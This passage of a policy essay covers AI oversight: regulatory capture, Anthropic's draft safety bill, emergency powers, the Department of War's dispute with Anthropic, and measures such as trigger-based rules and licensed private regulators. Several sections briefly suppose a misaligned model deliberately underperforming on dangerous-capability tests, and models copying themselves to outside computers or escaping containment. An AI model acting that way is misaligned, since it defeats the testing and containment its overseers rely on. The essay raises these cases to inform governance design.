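With €100 million of loans and a risk weight of 100%, a bank needed €8 million of capital. If its model cut the weight to 50%, it needed only €4 million and could use the other €4 million to support more lending. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks had the data and most of the experts. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German loan records and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, especially where they had the most to gain.

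Regulators agreed on a partial remedy in 2017. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the total calculated with a standard formula, regardless of the results of the bank's own models. If the bank in the example had only those loans, and the formula assigned them a weight of 100%, it would need at least €5.8 million in capital. As in Martimort's model, the authorities gave up some accuracy to reduce the gain from a misleading report.

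AI oversight bodies already depend on developers for information in a similar way. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. An AI regulator might never have understood the models at all, whereas the FAA lost its understanding of Boeing's designs over decades.

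### Evaluators whom developers choose

Outside evaluators can reduce this dependence, but they are less independent if the developer selects or pays them. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This is slightly overstated, since government bodies also test some models, though usually with the developer's permission. The federation wants a neutral body to assign auditors to companies.

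METR, the non-profit that investigated AI research at Anthropic, is a respected evaluator in this position. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, which lets METR see far more than an ordinary outsider. But Anthropic chose to grant that access and could remove non-public information from the published findings. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

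An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large the effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually were. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the rechecks. AI evaluation may also be harder to fix, because nobody can recheck a model's hidden intentions the way they can recheck a plant's emissions.

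### The bill Anthropic circulated

A company can influence oversight most easily before the law exists. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic then rewrote the framework as legislative text and gave the text to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October, and AI safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

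| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can order it, at first for up to 45 days | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence to judge the largest companies' safety measures | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Updating the standards | Commerce officials write some of the rules | Only Congress can strengthen them |
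| State laws | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Blocks similar duties, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

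*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft required courts to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but didn't mention the harm of not blocking it. Hashim thought the draft too rigid for a technology that changes so fast, but also thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act, including through better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

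*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft contained only part of what the company wanted. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws and said the damage thresholds came from California law. He defended the role of courts because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, and said courts could act quickly, as they do against urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards.

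On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer defence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 carries it in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei conceded that the text overrode too much state law and that the company should not have made it look like a complete bill. He had not read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), some congressional offices had asked for it, and Anthropic's team went beyond its task. Amodei promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum.

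Amodei also argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may be laxer than one that has to justify itself in court, because nothing forces it to work carefully. The record of the workplace safety agency OSHA only partly supports this, since the burden of justifying emergency standards led it to stop issuing them. But Mowshowitz notes that officials can also ask a court to stop an imminent danger at a workplace, and that the court can act before the employer has heard of the request. So court approval need not be slow if the law lets a judge halt a model first and hold the full hearing later.

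The episode is evidence only of an attempt to shape the law. Congress did not adopt the draft, and critics won a promise of changes within days of seeing it, though they saw it only because somebody leaked it. A clause overriding state laws is also not by itself a sign that companies wrote a bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the Great American AI Act contains one so sweeping that it makes an otherwise excellent bill harmful.

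### How strong the evidence of capture is

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

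| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures record what a small group of experts thought in or before 2024, when most of today's AI laws did not exist. They don't measure how often any channel changed a decision. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking.

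*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, analysed news articles about major international AI events. The study identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence of what companies tried, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without those efforts.

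Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people allege capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they argue that the accuser must say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Companies may like a rule that also serves the public, so their support for it doesn't prove capture.

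By that standard, the Basel II evidence is strong on what banks did but weaker on whether they intended the original rule to work that way. For AI, the first condition is the hardest to meet, because experts disagree about how much regulation the public interest requires. For example, whether people see the replacement of Colorado's original AI law as a correction or a surrender will depend on whether they thought the original was unworkable or sound.

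Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Even in the years of the 737 MAX, passengers were surely safer with the FAA than without it. They argue that governments can prevent or limit capture. One chapter of their book examines American states that pay advocates to represent consumers before the insurance regulator, so that officials hear from someone besides the companies.

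A company's support for stricter oversight does not show whether it is trying to capture the regulator. When OpenAI asked for more money for the government's testing centre, or Anthropic for compulsory tests, each may have been worried about catastrophe, hoping for an official seal of approval, or both. Compulsory tests can also hurt smaller rivals. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year, but 20% if it earns $50 million. Proposals are easier to judge than motives. For example, extra unconditional public funding would make the testing centre less dependent on companies, whoever asked for it.

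### Whether capture grows with age

Industry influence on AI oversight is already considerable. By Amodei's account, California's SB 1047 had almost no chance in 2024 unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and the legislator behind the milder SB 53 later made compromises to secure that neutrality. If so, large companies could all but block legislation before any American law on frontier AI existed. Amodei was involved in these debates and had a position to defend, and the governor may have had other reasons for the 2024 veto. But developers also decide whether American and British officials can test their unreleased models, so a new agency depends on them from its first day.

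If much of the capture has already happened, Bernstein's life cycle is a poor guide to AI. Institutions would be compromised as well as weak when transformative AI first arrives, and later agencies would have less integrity to lose. The choice between early and late oversight would then depend more on skill, law and the speed of AI than on capture.

AI companies' influence over their regulators could still grow. The companies are getting richer, and governments increasingly use the products of the companies they oversee. Public attention may fade once AI is ordinary. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent of the president. If so, a company with allies in the White House would not have to win over the agency. But this growth is not certain, because the more damage AI does, the more reason banks, hospitals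 and software companies will have to lobby for safer models, and they can afford to.

An agency can also improve while the industry gains more influence over it. Suppose a young agency could provide half the oversight that AI requires, but industry pressure undermines a fifth of its work, leaving 40%. Ten years later it could provide 80%, but pressure undermines half of its work, again leaving 40%. In this hypothetical case, capture cancels the benefit of experience. In aviation, experience helped much more than capture hurt, since flying kept getting safer while the FAA handed more of its checks to manufacturers. Capture outweighed experience in derivatives, since Congress gave the industry the deregulation it wanted in 2000.

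## How crises and emergency powers could weaken oversight

Industry influence usually builds over years, but a crisis can change who controls AI and what rules apply within days. If the first transformative AI brings mass unemployment, a huge cyberattack or the threat of war, governments may gain more power over AI companies than they ever had in calm times. That power would make people safer only if the officials who held it understood AI and somebody could correct their mistakes.

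### How power shifts in a crisis

The executive has an advantage when decisions are urgent, because a president can act alone, while a legislature needs a majority and a court has to wait for somebody to sue. Legislators often hand over power willingly because they don't want to be blamed if delay makes a disaster worse. During the banking panic of March 1933, the US House of Representatives passed the Emergency Banking Act after less than an hour of debate, and most members had no copy of the bill to read.

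Crises also bring secrecy, which can protect a failing programme from criticism. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress repeatedly extended the law that the agency later relied on, although many members did not know how the agency was using it. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. A federal privacy board then found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress voted to end the bulk collection in 2015. Officials could likewise misjudge a frontier model for years if they classified the evidence. Senators already found the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 too opaque.

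Temporary powers also tend to outlast their cause. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can end a national emergency against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, which takes two thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it in force. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

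### The ratchet argument and the case for executive leadership

The economist Robert Higgs built a theory of government growth on this tendency in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government expands in a crisis and only partly shrinks back afterwards, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Higgs cared more about the range of things government controls than about its size. The new powers last because officials and contractors who gained from them defend them, court rulings upholding them become precedents, and the public gets used to them. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for use in the First World War. President Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime 16 years later to close every bank in the country.

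The ratchet effect explains why emergency powers last, but not whether officials will use them well. It would help preserve a skilled testing body founded in an emergency as much as it would a secret censorship office.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that in an emergency the executive has the best information and can act fastest, so judges and legislators who second-guess it are likely to do more harm than good. They also doubt the ratchet theory, which holds that emergency restrictions outlast the emergency. American civil liberties recovered after the Civil War and both world wars, and they see no convincing reason why a society would keep restrictions it no longer needed. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

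Posner and Vermeule's argument about speed is strong for AI. If a model were copying itself to outside computers, few people would want to wait for a committee vote. Their argument about information is weaker, because AI companies know far more about their models than any president does. An official who acts quickly on poor information may stop the wrong model. The wars they discuss ended, which gave courts and legislatures a chance to recover, but rapid AI development could create a new reason for urgency every few months.

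### What studies of emergencies have found

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether democracies are more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They found that decline was 75% more likely. If the usual risk were 4% a year, for example, the risk under an emergency would be 7%, so most years under an emergency would still pass without a decline.

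This result does not establish that emergency powers cause the decline. A war or an economic collapse may produce both the emergency and the damage to democracy. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Some emergency measures, such as a ban on public meetings, also lower a country's democracy score directly, even if the government soon lifts them. Statistical controls help with only some of these problems, because governments do not declare emergencies at random.

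Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt come closer to identifying a cause, because they study natural disasters, which no leader can bring about. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt scored these provisions by how easily an executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. They used regressions to compare disaster deaths, controlling for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, contrary to their expectation that such powers would save lives. Human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

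Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But a country with weak public services and a history of coups might both write a strong emergency constitution and handle earthquakes badly. Presidential democracies also lost fewer lives than parliamentary democracies or autocracies, which suggests a strong elected executive can help in a disaster.

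Neither study measured the quality of technical regulators, and a country's nuclear inspectors might remain excellent while its democracy declined. The findings still matter for AI because oversight bodies make mistakes and usually need courts, legislators or journalists to expose them. If nobody dared to criticise a testing body, it would probably get worse without outsiders noticing.

### Leicht's argument about the years before superintelligence

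Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the worst political conditions to arrive just before the most important decisions. Leicht assumes that some years will pass between the wide use of AI that can do human-level work and the arrival of superintelligence. During those years, governments can still decide who develops superintelligence, under what safety rules, and whether anyone does. But human-level AI will by then have disrupted politics in three ways:

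- AI that can replace remote workers could take many white-collar jobs. The losses would fall on young, wealthy and politically influential people in every region, and governments might respond with crackdowns on AI or with welfare schemes they could not sustain.
- Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind quickly. Some might attack a rival before its AI made it too strong, as fear of a rival's progress contributed to earlier wars. Leicht's examples include Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Germany's decision for war in 1914.
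- Legislatures and agencies could lose track of what was happening. A shocking event might normally wake them up, but with shocks arriving on every subject at once, officials would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

Leicht also thinks good policy on superintelligence becomes possible only in this period. Until human-level AI is widely used, proposals on the necessary scale will sound too extreme to win support, and nobody will know enough about the route to superintelligence to write sensible rules. Leicht therefore considers most detailed proposals for governing superintelligence premature and would rather protect the conditions under which governments make good decisions.

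If Leicht is right, governments will understand the problem best when they are least able to act on it. Oversight would improve in time only if the turmoil settled before superintelligence arrived. A gap of a few months before superintelligence would be too short for new policy in any political climate, while 20 years might be long enough for institutions to recover. The argument applies best to a gap of perhaps two to five years, which is long enough for mass unemployment but too short for a new political settlement.

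Events in 2026 partly contradict Leicht's view of when serious policy becomes possible. AI had not yet caused mass unemployment, but members of both parties were already sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend dangerous models. But Congress has not passed it, and Leicht could reply that only a larger shock will produce a majority for it.

### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

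The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

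Anthropic refused. Amodei had told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He had also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two procurement laws. Neither law requires a declared national emergency. One normally requires advance notice, which the department skipped by claiming urgency.

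The department's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited Anthropic's insistence on limits beyond those the law sets, its "increasingly hostile" manner in the press and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth's underlying objection was that a private company should not have a veto over the armed forces. Many people who support Anthropic's restrictions could accept that principle, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

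The department had used two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's opinion.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeal court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
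| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, even with good motives |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because the government showed no urgency | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
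| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic could reach into a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fears. It had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

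The appeal court's majority deferred more to the department. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot use old versions indefinitely. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

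The appeal court had behaved much as Posner and Vermeule would predict. In April it had refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority pointed out that the model might still behave unpredictably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Any frontier model might behave unpredictably, so this reasoning could support excluding any developer.

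As of November, both rulings stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

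The dispute concerned the terms of a contract, so it is only indirect evidence about safety regulation. It could still weaken oversight by discouraging companies from being candid. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for some military task now has a reason to keep quiet, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat. Judicial review also took time, with the appeal ruling coming nearly seven months after the designation. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that period.

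### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

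Trump announced the force in a social media post, and Congress did not create it by law. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* notes that an earlier executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but changing the term gives no one power over a company. The force therefore has to rely on powers its members already hold. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a developer.

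The force was at work by 16 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began around then, they end in mid-February 2027. Companies had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord only days before he announced the force, so in about two weeks the administration went from asking companies to police themselves to demanding that they report incidents.

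A small group close to the president could improve oversight by making agencies share information and act on it, but it could also concentrate control. CAISSI's senior officials were due to move to the White House in the same month, so a few presidential appointees might soon decide what to test, what to publish and which companies to punish. None of the six named members is an AI researcher. Kupor used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Companies may also hesitate to report an incident to a group that includes Michael, who treated an executive's questions as a sign of hostility in his memo. After two months, it is too early to tell which of the force's effects will dominate.

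### Why some crises leave good agencies behind

Crises have also produced some of the most respected public bodies. Disasters led to lasting American regulators of aviation and medicines, and the banking panic of 1933 led to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits and inspects banks. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, while nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal insurance. The FDIC explains only part of that drop, because the weakest banks had already closed. It has lasted more than 90 years, and no depositor has lost insured money.

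The FDIC and the phone records programme both began in emergencies, but Congress debated deposit insurance openly and could easily see whether banks were still failing. Congress also made the insurance scheme temporary at first and had to vote again before making it permanent in 1935. The phone records law had expiry dates too, but they achieved little while legislators did not know what they were renewing.

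Even a well-informed legislature may keep renewing emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times. Just before it ended two years later, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Regular votes gave opponents a chance to object, but they did not return the law to what it was before the attacks.

Oversight also depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing. If American national emergencies expired unless Congress approved them, 51 senators could end one by voting against it, instead of the 67 they need now. Under the FRONTIER Act, which falls somewhere between these arrangements, suspension orders would expire on their own, but the Commerce Secretary could renew the longer ones without a vote in Congress. If renewal required such a vote, a deadlocked Congress might let a justified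 order expire while the model was still unsafe.

Preparation helped the FDIC as well. Members of Congress had proposed about 150 deposit insurance schemes over the previous half century, so legislators could choose among ideas that others had already criticised. The FDIC had less than four months to check the finances of nearly 8,000 banks, but bank examination was an established profession, so it could hire people who knew how. Winter and Bullock warn that a government without such expertise may respond to an AI crisis with rules that hurt the industry and don't help the public. An AI agency founded in a panic would have a much smaller profession to hire from than the FDIC did.

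## What governments can build before arrival

A government can train specialists for an AI crisis before one comes, so weak oversight when transformative AI first arrives is partly a choice. Some weakness is unavoidable, because no government controls how fast AI improves or knows in advance everything a new model will do. But the United States caused much of its present weakness by dropping its planned reporting rule and leaving its AI testing centre on $10 million a year. Watney, who heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that about $84 million a year would pay for a centre able to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. Watney largely blames inertia, competing priorities and a lack of political interest.

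### The case for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their strategy for preparing "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now, but build the staff, information channels and legal powers to regulate well if they have to. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real chance that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to handle them.
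3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight eventually.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

The fourth assumption is the easiest to test against history. Watney notes that the United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. But NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff, so it did not have to hire its engineers from scratch. Britain's AI Security Institute started with almost nobody and published its first tests of leading models about a year after the government announced the taskforce that became the institute. A rich government that treats the work as urgent can therefore build a useful testing team in about a year, though the British team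 had far fewer models to test than it would have now.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on it. A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, and avoiding a catastrophe would be worth far more. This is a good argument against saving money on a testing centre. The argument is weaker once a government has hired most of the available specialists, because more money then mainly raises their pay.

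Winter and Bullock would postpone detailed rules because bad rules are hard to remove and governments predict technology badly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, regulated home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant.

### Information, testing and people

Some information governments need is too sensitive to publish, such as how a company protects its models from theft. The American state laws rely mostly on published documents, which any researcher can check. Winter and Bullock want federal law to require companies to report the sensitive details privately as well, since few states could store or interpret them securely. They note that none of the AI companies covered by the abandoned federal reporting rule had objected to its basic idea.

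Employees often know of a danger before any report mentions it. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A programmer who noticed a model copying itself might have to rely on the state's general law, which protects people who report violations of the law. But releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview without warning, for example, could have done great harm and would probably have been legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect employees who tell the government about a serious and specific danger even if nobody has broken the law. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it generally does not protect people who report dangers that break no EU law.

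A government needs its own testers to understand what it learns. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the federal testing centre into law, give it a wider role and more money, and support independent testers such as METR. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Watney wants officials to arrange rapid security clearances for such experts, because many of the best researchers at AI companies were born abroad and cannot currently join classified discussions. Most reservists would probably work for AI companies, so the government would have to keep them from judging their own employers' models.

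Watney also proposes an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If such a board had existed with the power to demand records, OpenAI could not have withheld its logs after the Hugging Face break-in.

Two other measures protect a government's ability to act later. One is better security at AI companies, because a government cannot restrain a model that a foreign rival has already stolen. Winter and Bullock suggest voluntary security standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. The other is leaving state laws in place until Congress decides what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if state laws were removed first, it might take years to replace them.

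### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule early and have it take effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". For example, a law could require a developer to cut a model off from the internet once government testers find that it can copy itself to outside computers. Until then, the rule would cost companies almost nothing.

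A legislature debates a conditional rule before the danger appears, so once officials discover the danger, they only need to confirm the finding and notify companies. Suppose this takes two months, while an ordinary rule takes 36 months to make after the discovery. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would grow about 1.5-fold in two months and about 1,000-fold in 36.

The trigger is hard to choose. One that is too sensitive will restrict harmless models, and one that is too narrow may miss a dangerous model. A misaligned model might also deliberately do poorly on a test meant to detect dangerous capabilities. A law could reduce this problem by letting any one of several triggers bring the restrictions into force, such as a test result, a serious incident or a credible warning from an employee.

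A conditional rule also doesn't bind the legislature that passed it. In 2024, the EU set a date for its high-risk AI rules, then postponed them six days before they were due to apply. Companies would have the most reason to lobby against a conditional rule just as a model was about to trigger it.

### Definitions that an agency can update

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and that definition can go out of date before the rest of the law. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered a new model only if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had reported a cost of under $6 million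 for the final training run of R1's base model.

| | SB 1047's threshold | DeepSeek's base model | Could a state agency change the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | More than 10²⁶ | Roughly 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, from 2027 |
| Cost of computing | More than $100 million | Under $6 million | No |

The base model was below the operations threshold by a factor of about 30 and below the cost threshold by a factor of about 17. From January 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold every year, but *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that it could not change the cost threshold. Even if the agency had lowered the operations threshold to 10²⁴, the law would not have covered DeepSeek's model, because a model had to exceed both thresholds and only a new bill could have lowered the one for cost.

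A fixed cost threshold also loosens as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy almost three times as much computing after three years, so a developer could train a much larger model without being covered by the law.

Winter and Bullock say DeepSeek would have made SB 1047's $100 million threshold "more or less obsolete", which slightly overstates its effect. The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's base model leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the later training that turned that model into R1. The largest American developers were also still spending more than $100 million on their best models, so the bill would have covered them.

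The fixed figure probably had a political purpose. Winter and Bullock note that earlier versions of the bill had no cost threshold, and think legislators added one to assure small companies that the law would not affect them. A year later, legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation from SB 53, a change that a California Assembly analysis lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. An updatable definition is better for oversight, but it gives companies less certainty, so legislators may give it up to win votes.

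*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends another solution, which is to define the companies a law covers instead of the models. Developers change their models almost every week, and it can be hard to tell when an altered model counts as a new one. A law that covers the whole company also reaches models it uses only in-house. But a small company that the law doesn't cover might build a dangerous model cheaply. A law could cover both large developers and any model that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities, but only if somebody tests the small companies' models.

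### Private regulators with public licences

If governments cannot hire enough experts, they could license private bodies to do much of the oversight. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the results they want and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded.

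To guard against biological weapons, the government would first announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A public panel of experts would then license testers whose methods give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would keep checking the testers' results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any tester whose work was poor. Testing companies could pay market salaries, attract investors, and change their methods without waiting for a new law.

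The policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He expects society to be least prepared at the frontier, where new abilities appear first. Under his proposal, a developer could meet a private body's safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

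Ball's incentive does less to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Certification would not protect a company from lawsuits if a model it was using in-house escaped and caused damage. This is sensible, because the company keeps a reason to prevent escapes, but a company worried mainly about escapes would gain little by joining.

Companies may prefer a lenient regulator, and auditors who depend on the companies they check tend to report too little. Ball proposes to counter this by making every developer lose its protection if the government revokes the licence of the private body that certified it. But if one body had certified three of the five largest developers, officials might hesitate to punish all three for one company's failure.

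Both proposals therefore still need a competent public body. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the checks on Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where governments relied on others and supervised them badly. They also warn that a market with only two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. They hope governments will save effort by supervising five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies, but so few companies build frontier models that the saving would be small.

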